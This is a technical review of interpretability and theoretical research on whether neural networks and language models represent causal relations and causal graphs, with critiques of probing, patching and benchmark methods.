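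### Finishing a sentence after "so" or "but"

In linguistics, discourse relations are the links between clauses, such as cause, contrast and example. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, looked for the connections in GPT-2 medium that process these relations. Their prompts listed two continuations and then gave a first clause followed by a connective. The model should choose "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but".

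The first clauses came from texts that linguists had annotated with discourse relations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative continuations, and one of the researchers checked 40 of the 27,754 examples. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, scored close to chance on this task at first, so the researchers trained it on separate examples until it got about 80% right.

Patching every connection in turn would have been slow. The researchers instead estimated the effect of patching a connection $e$ from the "so" prompt into the "but" prompt:

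$$g(e) \approx (z_{\text{so}} - z_{\text{but}}) \cdot \nabla L$$

Here $z_{\text{so}}$ and $z_{\text{but}}$ are the activations that the connection carries in the two prompts. $L$ is the model's preference for the "so" continuation, and $\nabla L$ is how fast $L$ changes with each number in the activation. If the activation is a single number that is 2 higher after "so" than after "but", and each unit raises $L$ by 0.3, the estimate is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Computing this estimate was about 1,000 times faster than patching.

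The connections with the largest estimates form the circuit for that relation. To test a circuit, the researchers patched all its connections at once and measured its faithfulness, the share of the full model's preference that the patch restores. If the full model prefers the right continuation by 7 points and the patched run by 6.3, faithfulness is 90%. Across 13 relations, circuits with about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the model, reached roughly 90%. Random circuits of that size had almost no effect. A circuit for a different task, completing sentences like "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to", levelled off at around 50%, so part of the score isn't specific to discourse.

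The 13 relations come from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text. Miao and Kan also tested these circuits on three other collections, two of which use different schemes for classifying relations. With about 200 connections, the newspaper circuits did nearly as well as circuits found in the new collections. They did worst on players' chat messages from a board game, reaching only 50% faithfulness with 100 connections. The researchers translated each scheme's labels into the newspaper scheme and used the same connectives throughout, so "Explanation" in the chat messages became "Reason" and got the word "because". The results show transfer to new texts and annotators, but not to new ways of expressing a cause.

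#### Is there a circuit for causes?

The newspaper scheme has two causal relations. In "Result", the cause comes first ("so"), and in "Reason", the effect comes first ("because"). If GPT-2 used one concept of "causes" for both relations, we might expect their circuits to be unusually alike. Miao and Kan merged the two circuits, which have 1,000 connections each, into one with 564. Merging other pairs of related relations, such as "then" with "previously", left 565 to 575. The merged circuits seem to consist of the connections that both members of a pair use. If so, the two causal relations have no more in common than the other pairs do.

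The circuits for any two relations, even unrelated ones, shared between 80 and 120 of their 200 connections, whereas the circuit for the John-and-Mary task shared only about 20 with them. The amount of overlap did not predict how well a circuit for one relation worked on another (correlation −0.007). Many of the shared connections probably deal with what every prompt required: reading a connective and choosing between two continuations.

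Causal relations were also among the harder ones for the model. For most relations, a specific circuit worked better than a merged one, but for Reason and Result, the merged circuit did as well or better. Miao and Kan suggest that the specific circuits had overfitted to their examples.

More fundamentally, patching can detect only components whose activations depend on the connective, because both prompts contain "Bob is hungry" and both continuations. To choose "he goes to the canteen", the model also has to connect hunger with eating. A component that made this connection in the same way after "so" and "but" would have an estimated effect of zero. The circuits therefore show how a connective influences the choice, but knowledge of what causes what could be in other components.

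### "Able" or "unable"

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, compared just two relations, causation and antithesis, in newer models. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B sentences with a blank that the models had to fill with "able" or "unable". At first, "so" always went with "able" and "yet" with "unable". To prevent the models from relying on the connective alone, the researchers added unfavourable verbs and negation:

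| First clause | After "so she was ... to join the team" | After "yet she was ... to join the team" |
|---|---|---|
| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80. The researchers patched activations between sentences that differed only in the connective and the answer. In Llama, patching early and middle layers at "so" or "yet" could reverse the answer, while patching at the end of the prompt began to reverse it around layer 15 of 32. They conclude that the earlier layers encode a causal or contrastive meaning at the connective, and that later layers mostly pass on a decision.

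The models needed more than the connective to fill these blanks, but they didn't necessarily need a concept of cause. Let $m$ be +1 for "so" and −1 for "yet", let $v$ be +1 for a favourable verb and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let $n$ be −1 if the clause contains "not" and +1 otherwise. The right answer is "able" exactly when

$$m \times v \times n = +1$$

For "She breaks rules, yet", this gives (−1) × (−1) × 1 = +1, so the answer is "able". A model could follow the rule by tracking what sounds good or bad, without representing that breaking rules keeps people off teams.

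The probe results fit this simpler account just as well. Bhattacharyya and Wein's probes could predict the answer, the sentiment of the verb, and the sentiment of the whole first clause from Llama's attention heads at "so" and "yet", but no probe tested for the relation itself. Probes on some heads in layer 3 already predicted the answer almost perfectly at the connective, so patching there may have transferred the answer ("able" or "unable") rather than the causal relation.

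Another patching experiment could test whether the activation at "so" represents the relation or the answer. "He studied hard, so he was" and "She breaks rules, yet she was" both have the answer "able". An experimenter could copy the activation at "so" in the first sentence over the activation at "yet" in the second. If the copied activation represents the relation, the model should treat the second sentence as "She breaks rules, so she was" and predict "unable", but if it represents the answer, the model should still predict "able".

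A component that distinguishes "so" from "yet" might represent only whether an outcome matched expectations, which is narrower than causation. "John studied hard, yet he failed" makes sense only if studying normally helps people pass. Causation and antithesis therefore rely on the same causal belief, and the connective marks whether the expected effect happened.

Sentences without connectives would be a better test. A circuit for causes should also matter when the model reads "It poured all night. The cellar flooded." In a small experiment, Miao and Kan disrupted circuits while GPT-2 read 100 pairs of clauses with no connective. Disrupting the contrast circuits had the largest effect, but they report no results for the causal circuits. It would also be useful to test whether the cause-to-effect concept vector from *Causality ≠ Invariance* responds to such sentences, since its prompts were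 word pairs with no "so" or "because".

### The causal parrots objection

Language models often answer correctly when asked about causes, such as whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude. But Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that the models are only reciting causal facts from their training text.

The argument starts from a theorem that observations alone, without further assumptions, can't determine what causes what. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person (correlation 0.79), probably because wealth contributes to both. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. It seems to follow that no language model, however large, could learn causes from observations alone.

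Text provides a way around this because it contains other people's causal conclusions. Someone can infer from measurements that altitude lowers temperature, or read it in an encyclopedia. Zečević and colleagues describe this with structural causal models, which are sets of equations for how each variable is produced. In their account, a variable in one such model can be a causal fact about another model. In their view, a language model learns correlations among these facts, so it can connect "altitude", "temperature" and "causes" without learning how altitude affects temperature.

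The researchers' central claim, which they call a conjecture, is that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and giving it was the best way to reduce training error. To prove this, they would have to identify where the causal facts in the data came from and show that those facts were the best answers for training. They consider these steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they only tested how well models answer.

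Researchers tested models on 20 questions about chains such as "A causes B, B causes C. Does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% right, and two other models got 50% and 20%. GPT-4 got them all right, but an earlier version of the paper was public before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the questions may have been in its training data. With worked examples, GPT-3 got 100%, though a model that always answers "yes" would get 75%. Some questions used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". On a set that mixed real and invented words, GPT-4 got 87% right, and 100% with worked examples. It can't have memorized facts about Quabs, so anyone who argues that it only recites memorized facts has to count the rule "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" as one of those facts.

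That makes the conjecture hard to refute, but also less relevant to meta-concepts. A rule that works for any A, B and C is close to what a concept of "causes" should provide, even if the model learned it from text. People also learn most of what they know about altitude and temperature from others. The objection is about where a model's causal knowledge comes from, but the question here is whether the model represents the relation in a form it can apply to new cases.

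### CLadder, a test with invented facts

One way to prevent recitation is to put all the facts in the prompt and make some of them false. CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, does this. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains, its authors began with small causal graphs of variables that each have two values. A program calculates the answer to a question about each graph, and templates turn the graph and the question into English. The benchmark has about 10,000 questions on three levels:

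- association, such as how likely wet ground is when it rains;
- intervention, such as whether the ground would get wet if someone turned on a hose;
- counterfactuals, such as whether the ground would have stayed dry if it hadn't rained.

*Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024) describes three versions of the stories. Commonsense stories agree with everyday beliefs, anti-commonsense stories put familiar things in fictional causal relations, and nonsensical stories use meaningless words. A model that relied on recall should do well only on the commonsense stories.

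*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder tests formal reasoning with the graph and all the numbers supplied in the prompt. Models that reason in text before they answer now do well on such questions. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 89.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1 on 100 questions, but warns that an overall score can mislead because the questions vary greatly in difficulty.

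High scores may not require causal reasoning either. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which reports scores mostly above 88% for GPT-5.6 Sol, examined the code that generates CLadder. The code makes answers predictable at three levels, so a model could guess them from how the questions were built, even though CLadder's false facts prevent it from reciting them.

### Right inside, wrong in the answer?

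A model that answers a CLadder question wrongly may still have worked out the causal relation but failed to report it. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, claim that this happens often. In one of their examples, a story states that smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe of the model's activations finds the answer that fits the story, but the model gives the answer that fits common belief.

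Researchers tested nine chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 anti-commonsense items. Each model had to answer immediately with "yes" or "no". They trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, using only commonsense items, and applied it unchanged to the anti-commonsense ones. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time. The largest model, at 50.0%, did no better than one about a tenth of its size.

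Ding and Zhang checked several other explanations. The probe still scored above 91% when they fixed the layer in advance, so its score did not depend on picking the best layer after seeing the results. Probes trained on random labels reached only 64–69%. Applying the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers gave near-chance results, so the probe was using information that the output layer would not yet have decoded as an answer.

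#### Two different questions

The gap of almost 50 points is hard to interpret because the probe and the model seem to have been tested on different questions. For each item, the probe had to distinguish between a question about whether the cause produced the effect and one about whether the effect produced the cause. Its score of 96.9% fits 155 correct out of 160 questions, but no whole number out of 80 gives that figure. The models' answers come from 80 questions, 47.5% of which had the answer "yes". These appear to be CLadder's original questions, which can require a calculation. A small model that has to reply with a single word might get the calculation wrong even if it represents which thing is the cause.

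The claim that the models fell back on common belief is also doubtful. If they had, they should have done well on commonsense items and badly on anti-commonsense ones. But Qwen2.5 7B got 53.7% of the commonsense items and 50.0% of the anti-commonsense items right, which looks more like guessing.

A different experiment in the same study is more convincing because it used the direct question of whether the cause in the story produces the effect. The right answer was always "yes", but Qwen2.5 7B answered "yes" on only 26% of the anti-commonsense items. When it had to choose between "cause → effect" and "effect → cause", it was right 98.8% of the time. The model could therefore report the direction in one format but not in another. The correct arrow was apparently always option A, so a preference for that letter may have helped. That preference can't be the whole explanation, since the model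 chose A only about 38% of the time when A meant "Yes, it causes it" and B meant "No".

The models may also have answered a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. After a story in which smoking prevents cancer, a question about the effects of smoking could be about the story or the real world, so some answers counted as wrong may have been right about the real world. Asking about a "real" cause reduced the largest model's rate of "yes" answers from 69% to 24%.

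### What did the probe read?

A probe can tell the two questions in a pair apart without representing causal direction. The earlier example of the fep and the dob, two invented machine parts, shows why.

| Story | Question | Right answer | Question names the cause first | Question keeps the story's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fep turns the dob. | Does the fep turn the dob? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
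| The fep turns the dob. | Does the dob turn the fep? | No | No | No |
| The fep turns the dob. | Does the dob turn because of the fep? | Yes | No | No |
| The dob turns because of the fep. | Does the fep turn the dob? | Yes | Yes | No |
| The dob turns because of the fep. | Does the dob turn the fep? | No | No | Yes |

When a story mentions the cause first, the study's paired questions are like the first two rows. A probe can then get both right using the answer, whether the question names the cause first, or whether the two names appear in the same order in the question as in the story. Only the other rows distinguish these possibilities. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the question's format.

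The random-label test does not solve this problem, because it gave both questions in a pair the same random label. It could detect a probe that had memorized particular causes and effects, but not one that relied on word order. The stories contradict common belief, but that does not solve the problem either. Smoking affects cancer whether it causes cancer or prevents it, so a probe that only distinguished "Does smoking affect cancer?" from "Does cancer affect smoking?" would be right even if it did not use the story's claim about smoking.

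#### The wording controls

Ding and Zhang rely more on a second set of items, in which they varied the causal relation while controlling the wording. The six kinds of item, with 24 examples each, included:

- one thing directly causing another, without any causal words;
- a common cause behind both things;
- two things that merely occur together;
- the word "cause" in a text whose evidence contradicts it;
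- direct and common-cause stories that report the same observations and differ only in what happens after an intervention.

In Qwen2.5 14B, both the probe and the model's spoken answer were right on every item. The results were the same in Mistral 7B.

These controls are good evidence that the models don't just react to the word "cause" and can distinguish a direct cause from a correlation when the text gives enough information. But they don't show that the probe detects a causal relation. The right answer was "yes" for every direct cause and "no" for everything else, and the models always answered correctly. The researchers took these activations from each model's last layer, where the model is about to produce its answer, so a probe that detected only "yes" or "no" would also have scored 100%. In none of the six kinds of item does the second thing cause the first, so the controls test whether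 there is a direct link, which is a different property from the one in the main experiment.

The probe in the main experiment may therefore be detecting word order, though it is unlikely to be detecting the model's final answer. Word order matters less in the controls, but there the probe may be detecting the answer.

Results on transfer are also mixed. The best result comes from a probe trained on CLadder and tested on CounterBench, another set of causal questions, which uses invented words. The probe got 84% and 91% on two kinds of question, so it doesn't depend on CLadder's vocabulary. These scores are from layer 24, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. At layer 16, which they used in other experiments, the scores were 51% and 61%.

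Probes did worse when the wording of CLadder itself changed. The researchers rewrote the questions in five ways, including a passive version and a Chinese one. Probes scored at least 95% on the wording they were trained on but averaged 67% on a different wording. The probe trained on the passive version scored exactly 50% on the original, although a representation of causal direction should not depend on whether a sentence is passive.

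In one case, the probe did worse than the model, reversing the usual pattern. When the researchers left both kinds of intervention story out of the probe's training, it got only 8% of the direct ones right, while the model answered all of them correctly. If a correct probe and a wrong answer show that a model contains information it can't use in its answers, this result would have to mean that the model answered correctly without having the information it needed. More likely, the probe had learned a cue that indicated the wrong answer in the new stories.

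### Erasing, swapping and copying

To find out whether the models use this information, Ding and Zhang altered activations in the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B. They found the direction along which the activations for paired questions differed most and erased it. The difference between the model's outputs for the two questions in a pair, measured by KL divergence, fell by 96%. Erasing a random direction had almost no effect, and erasing a direction derived from nonsensical stories reduced the difference by 32%.

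This result is close to guaranteed. Suppose the last-layer activations for two paired questions are (5, 1) and (5, −1). Erasing the second number, the only one that differs, leaves (5, 0) for both, so the outputs must be the same, whether that number represented causal direction, word order or anything else. The problem is worse at the last layer because almost no computation follows that could depend on other information.

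Another of their comparisons counts against a causal interpretation. When they used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict the label, the difference between the outputs fell by only 22%. If that information had caused the difference, removing it should have eliminated most of the difference.

The researchers then moved activations along the direction they had found, without erasing it. Accuracy on the anti-commonsense items rose from 50.0% to 51.2%, a change of one item in 80. With so few items, they could not have detected an effect much smaller than ten percentage points. The test also replaced each item's value along the direction with the average for commonsense items, which was only about half a standard deviation away, and did not try to reverse cause and effect. Even if the direction did represent which thing is the cause, there would be little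 reason to expect this change to reverse an answer.

Copying whole activations had a much larger effect. Ding and Zhang took 42 items the model got wrong and replaced each item's last-layer activation with that of a commonsense item the model got right. The model then answered 24 of the 42 correctly, or 57%. It answered 31% correctly with activations from random items, and none correctly when each item's own activation was copied back. They conclude that the copied activation carries enough information to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

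But the researchers copied the activation at the last token, after the last layer. The model computes its answer from that activation alone, so after the swap it must give the answer it gave for the other item. If that answer was "yes" and "yes" was also right for the first item, the swap counts as a correction. The 57% is therefore just the share of pairs in which the two right answers matched. It would have been the same if the copied activation had contained only "yes" or "no".

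These interventions therefore don't support the claim that the models use a representation of causal direction. The best-supported finding comes from the models' answers, not their activations. Given the same story, a model can choose the right arrow and still answer "no" when asked about the cause. That is a good reason not to judge a model's causal knowledge by a single question format, especially when the model has to answer in one word.

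### Missing tests

The most important missing test would change the causal direction while keeping the answer the same, as the fep and dob questions do. A probe for which part is the cause should give the same result for "Does the fep turn the dob?" and "Does the dob turn because of the fep?", even when the story mentions the dob first. Researchers would have to train the probe on some of these wordings and test it on others.

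Ding and Zhang separated causes from correlations mostly in items that the models answered correctly. The two exceptions conflict. With terse wording, Mistral wrongly answered "yes" to every item in which two things merely occur together, but the probe still classified them correctly, so it can't have been detecting just the answer there. With another wording, Qwen2.5 7B got 38% of such items right and the probe only 17%. The claim about hidden knowledge needs more comparisons where the models answer incorrectly. For example, smokers could get less cancer in one story because smoking prevents it, and in another because smokers in that town happen to exercise more. Both stories contain the same correlation and contradict common belief. If a model answered both incorrectly but a probe still told them apart, the probe would have found something closer to a cause.

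None of their items separates cause from order in time. Causes usually come before their effects, so a probe for "cause" could be a probe for "earlier". A story could test this by stating that a bell rings at noon and a kettle boils at one o'clock, and that the kettle boils even on days when someone stops the bell. A probe that labelled the bell as the cause would be tracking time, because the bell doesn't make the kettle boil.

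An intervention must happen early enough for the model to use the altered activation. The swap between fep and dob stories proposed earlier would meet this requirement if done in a middle layer, because it copies an activation before the model reads the question. If the copied activation represents the direction of causation, the model should also choose the opposite arrow, whichever letter labels it.

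## Do networks learn the causal structure behind their data?

A model that represents one causal link, such as rain wetting the ground, may not represent how rain, rivers and drains all affect one another. Researchers have proved that an agent which copes well with enough changes in its environment must encode a whole causal system in its decisions. They have also decoded parts of such systems from the activations of a small transformer. There is much less evidence that networks have a general concept of "causes" that they could apply to any new system.

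### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

In a structural causal model, each variable has an equation stating how its causes and chance produce it. Suppose $X$ is the number of hours it rains, $Y$ is the depth of water in a barrel in centimetres, and $U$ is the depth before the rain:

$$Y := 2X + U$$

The symbol := means that the right side produces the left side. Ordinary algebra lets us rewrite the equation as $X = (Y - U)/2$, but the barrel doesn't produce the rain. A causal graph leaves out the numbers and shows only which variables produce which, here with arrows from $X$ to $Y$ and from $U$ to $Y$.

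An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If someone fills the barrel to 11 cm by hand, $Y$ becomes 11 and $X$ stays the same. Finding 11 cm of water in the barrel, by contrast, is evidence that it rained.

A counterfactual asks what would have happened in a case that someone has already observed. Suppose it rained for one hour and the barrel then held 5 cm. How much would it have held after four hours of rain? Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, divide the answer into three steps:

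1. Infer the chance term from the facts: $U = 5 - 2 \times 1 = 3$.
2. Intervene on the cause: $X = 4$.
3. Predict the effect, keeping the same chance term: $Y = 2 \times 4 + 3 = 11$.

Without the observation, we would have to use an average value for $U$. If barrels held 1 cm on average before the rain, the best prediction for four hours would be 9 cm.

### Three claims about a network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that helps to separate claims about causal structure. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $w$ is a living room, a camera turns it into an input $\alpha(w)$, and the network's early layers turn the input into activations $f_1(\alpha(w))$. The activations contain a world model if a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, can read a simplified description of the room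 from them:

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

Here $\varphi(w)$ could be the robot's position on a floor plan. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can compute the description directly from the input, and "emergent" if none can compute it from the output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, which experimenters can test by changing the world model. It is "local" if it works only in some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

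The definition covers the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A position on a floor plan doesn't indicate what would happen if someone moved the sofa. But we can extend the definition to causal structure by letting $\varphi(w)$ be the causal graph itself. "The network learned the causal structure" could then mean any of these:

- An analyst can extract the graph from the network, perhaps by asking it many questions and doing a long calculation on the answers.
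- The network holds the graph. A simple function can read the graph from the activations but not from the input, and editing it changes the network's answers as the new graph requires.
- The network has a general notion of cause, which it also applies to graphs it has not met before.

Extraction is much easier to achieve than the other two. A program can play tic-tac-toe by looking up every sequence of moves in a table. An analyst could work out the rules from the table, but Li and colleagues think it is unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

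### Agents that adapt to changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves from five premises that any agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

1. A causal graph with probabilities describes the environment and includes every common cause of its variables. The agent may observe only some of them.
2. The agent makes a decision and receives a score. Its decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the score. A weather forecaster satisfies this premise, but a robot that moves objects doesn't.
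3. The best way to decide depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single policy is best in every case.
4. Interventions can change any variable in the environment, alone or in random mixtures, and the agent knows which change has occurred.
5. After every such change, and without retraining, the agent's average score is at most $\delta$ below the best possible score. This shortfall is the agent's regret.

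For almost all such environments, the agent's decisions therefore determine an approximate causal graph, with probabilities, of the variables that influence the score. The graph is exact when $\delta$ is zero. For small $\delta$, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing.

The proof looks for mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent has to say whether the ground is wet, without seeing it. With probability $q$ someone dries the ground, and otherwise someone makes it rain. If rain wets the ground with probability $p$, the ground is wet with probability $(1 - q)p$, and the agent should switch from "wet" to "dry" when this falls below one half. If it switches at $q = 0.375$, then

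$$p = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.375} = 0.8$$

A similar experiment in which someone prevents rain would give the probability of wet ground without rain. If the two probabilities differ, rain affects whether the ground is wet. We can infer both probabilities from the agent's decisions, even though it never stated them.

The fifth premise is very demanding because it covers interventions on every variable, including those the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that adapt to fewer changes need only part of the causal graph. They also note that rewarding an agent for adapting doesn't guarantee that it can learn to. If its training data fit both "rain causes wetness" and "wetness causes rain", it can't learn which is right, so it can't adapt to every change. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that any existing language model has a causal model. Someone would first have to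 show that the language model adapts as well as the premises require.

#### New goals instead of new environments

A later theorem drops the premise that decisions leave the environment alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can see the full state of its environment and has to carry out sequences of goals, such as reaching one place and then another. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. An analyst can then use its choices to estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

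$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The analyst offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's first action indicates which one is more likely to succeed. Many such choices narrow down the probability. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and at most 0.06 when $n$ is 201.

The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent picks the better action whether the chances of success are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. But the method can work even when an agent doesn't fully meet the theorem's condition. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the extracted probabilities still had a low average error.

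An agent that can pursue new goals may need less causal knowledge than one that can adapt to new environments. Suppose a sensor and an alarm always change in the same time step. To plan, the agent needs to know how its actions affect the pair, but not which one sets off the other. If someone disconnected one of them, the agent would need to know that too.

#### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show what an analyst can infer from an agent's decisions. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model. A huge table that listed a good decision for every change would satisfy the first theorem, although no entry in it would stand for "rain causes wetness". A network could also spread the same information over many layers in a form that no linear probe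 can read. The theorems therefore support the claim that an analyst can extract a causal graph, but determining whether the network represents that graph requires examining its activations.

### Reading a graph from a forecaster

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, extracted causal graphs from transformers trained only to forecast time series. Their method measures how much a forecast changes when one past value changes slightly. Suppose a river's level depends on its own level and the rainfall of the previous day:

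$$\text{river}_t = 0.5\,\text{river}_{t-1} + 2\,\text{rain}_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

Umbrella sales rise with rainfall, so they are correlated with the next day's river level. But if the forecaster already knows the rainfall, sales add nothing. The forecast changes by 2 for each unit of rain and by 0 for each umbrella, so the graph should have an arrow from rain to the river and none from umbrellas. In general, when the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, variable $j$ affects variable $i$ after a delay of $\ell$ steps exactly if

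$$G^{\ell}_{j,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right] > 0$$

where $f_i$ is the ideal forecast of variable $i$. Wang and colleagues prove a more general version of this rule under four assumptions:

- hidden variables don't create misleading correlations;
- every effect comes at least one time step after its cause;
- the forecaster sees far enough back to include all the causes;
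- no two effects cancel exactly.

In practice, they estimated each past value's influence with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces an output back through the network and divides credit for it among the inputs. They kept the $k$ strongest candidate causes for each variable. On simulated data, the transformers on average matched or beat standard methods at recovering the true causal graphs, and their advantage was clearest with many variables or long delays.

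The graphs became less accurate as the number of hidden variables increased. For example, rain increases umbrella sales and raises the river. If rainfall isn't recorded, umbrella sales help to forecast the river's level, so the method draws a false arrow from umbrellas to the river. Adding a second algorithm that allows for hidden causes made the graphs considerably more accurate.

The title overstates the results. The theorem applies to any model that forecasts well enough, so it isn't specific to transformers or to what they represent. The analyst sets the direction of every arrow by assuming that causes precede effects, and also chooses how many arrows to keep. The network provides good forecasts, and the analyst can extract a causal graph from them if the assumptions hold.

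Other researchers have looked for causal graphs in a network's components. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) interprets the attention matrices of GPT models as encodings of causal structure. But raw attention may be a poor guide, since it revealed little about the graph in Wang and colleagues' deep transformers, although it was much more accurate in transformers with one layer. Lade, Jasti and colleagues dispute a similar claim about Mamba, a different type of network, in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*. Mamba's input and output weights had seemed to reveal which variables help to predict which others.

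### Decoding a causal model and editing it

The best evidence that a network can hold a causal graph comes from Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They generated every causal system of the form

$$V_j := U_j + w_{jj} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} V_i$$

with four variables and ten weights, each −1, 0 or 1. The weight $w_{12}$, for example, states how $V_1$ affects $V_2$, and a weight of 0 means there is no arrow. This gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ systems. Each has an arbitrary four-letter name, such as "A R T Q", which contains no readable information about its weights.

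The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in two kinds of text. One kind named a system and gave noisy measurements from it, often after an intervention. The other gave a few observations and interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual answers. For 1,000 systems, the transformer saw only measurements and never a counterfactual answer.

The network still answered counterfactual questions about those systems almost perfectly. Its average error was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always giving the average answer. It can't have memorized these answers, so it must have learned something about each system from the measurements and combined it with a way of answering counterfactuals it had learned from other systems.

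Butkus and Kriegeskorte then trained linear probes to read the ten weights from the residual stream at the last letter of a system's name. They tested the probes on 1,000 systems that the probes hadn't been trained on. For the six weights that represent arrows, the probes were right 65–77% of the time at the best layer for each weight, compared with 33% for guessing. They read only $w_{11}$ perfectly, and that weight is a constant added to $V_1$, not a causal link. The activations at this position therefore contain much of the graph in linear form, but not all of it. The network may encode the rest nonlinearly.

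To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers edited it. In their worked example, they adjusted the activations in layer 3 until the probe for $w_{12}$ read 1 instead of 0, which adds an arrow from $V_1$ to $V_2$. The network's answers were then correct for the edited system. This is much better evidence than extraction alone. But the probe for $w_{12}$ was right only about 40% of the time at layer 3, so it is unclear why an edit guided by it worked so well. Success rates over many edits, including ones that remove arrows, would be more informative than one example.

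The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that networks trained to predict passively observed data can learn only associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply that such data can include descriptions of interventions, as the training text in their experiment did and as ordinary language does.

### Counterfactuals in a new context

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer learned about each system over the course of training. Miller and colleagues tested whether small networks can work out an unfamiliar relationship from a single prompt. Each prompt gave pairs of $x$ and $y$ from an equation $Y = \beta X + U$, with a new slope $\beta$, then pointed to one pair and asked what $y$ would have been for a different $x$. The correct answer is

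$$y^{\text{CF}} = y + \beta(x^{\text{CF}} - x)$$

For the barrel, this gives $5 + 2 \times (4 - 1) = 11$. The network has to estimate the slope from the examples and copy the right pair, but it doesn't have to calculate $U$ separately. Miller and colleagues prove that a similar shortcut exists whenever $U$ can be worked out from $x$ and $y$.

A 12-layer transformer gave nearly optimal answers when the prompt contained enough examples. Three older types of network also learned the task, though less well. A transformer without attention didn't improve with more examples, which makes sense because it couldn't copy information from earlier positions. The error fell when the researchers spread eight attention heads over more layers. More varied training data also helped. Transformers could also learn versions of the task with curved relationships or with noise that multiplies the effect.

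These results show that a network can apply a counterfactual procedure to new numbers, but the procedure needn't involve a concept of cause. $X$ was always the cause, and no third variable affected both $X$ and $Y$, so the slope of the line through the examples was also the causal effect. A network that only fitted lines would also give the right answers. A better test would include prompts in which a third variable produces part of the correlation, as wealth probably does for chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes.

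### Should a predictor use only causes?

A network can even predict a variable better from its effects than from its causes. Wet ground, for example, is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. Arpit (2026) studied this problem in *CausalNTP*, using transformers that read the values of variables from a fixed causal graph and predict the value of one of them. The predicted variable's direct causes always appear before it in the text, but its effects may too. A variable's value sometimes flips sign at random, and its effects then inherit the flipped value.

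Suppose the causes imply a value of 5, which chance reverses to −5 in 10% of cases. A predictor that uses only the causes does best by predicting $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 4$. A predictor that also sees an effect might be able to tell when the sign has changed. If it can always tell, the average squared errors are:

| Predictor | Error on the actual value | Error on the value implied by the causes |
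|---|---|---|
| Uses only the causes | 9 | 1 |
| Also uses an effect | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary training rewards a network for accurately predicting a variable's actual value, so it favours using the variable's effects. Arpit proves that this conflicts with learning to ignore effects whenever they can appear before the variable being predicted. Always putting causes before effects in the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the network then isn't trained to ignore effects and does worse on tests where they come first.

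Arpit's remedy is to add altered values of other variables to the text and train the network to give the same answer. These variables include effects, indirect causes and unrelated variables. In a trial on school mathematics problems, training with either irrelevant facts or hints about the answer helped mainly against the kind of addition used in training. Training with both worked better.

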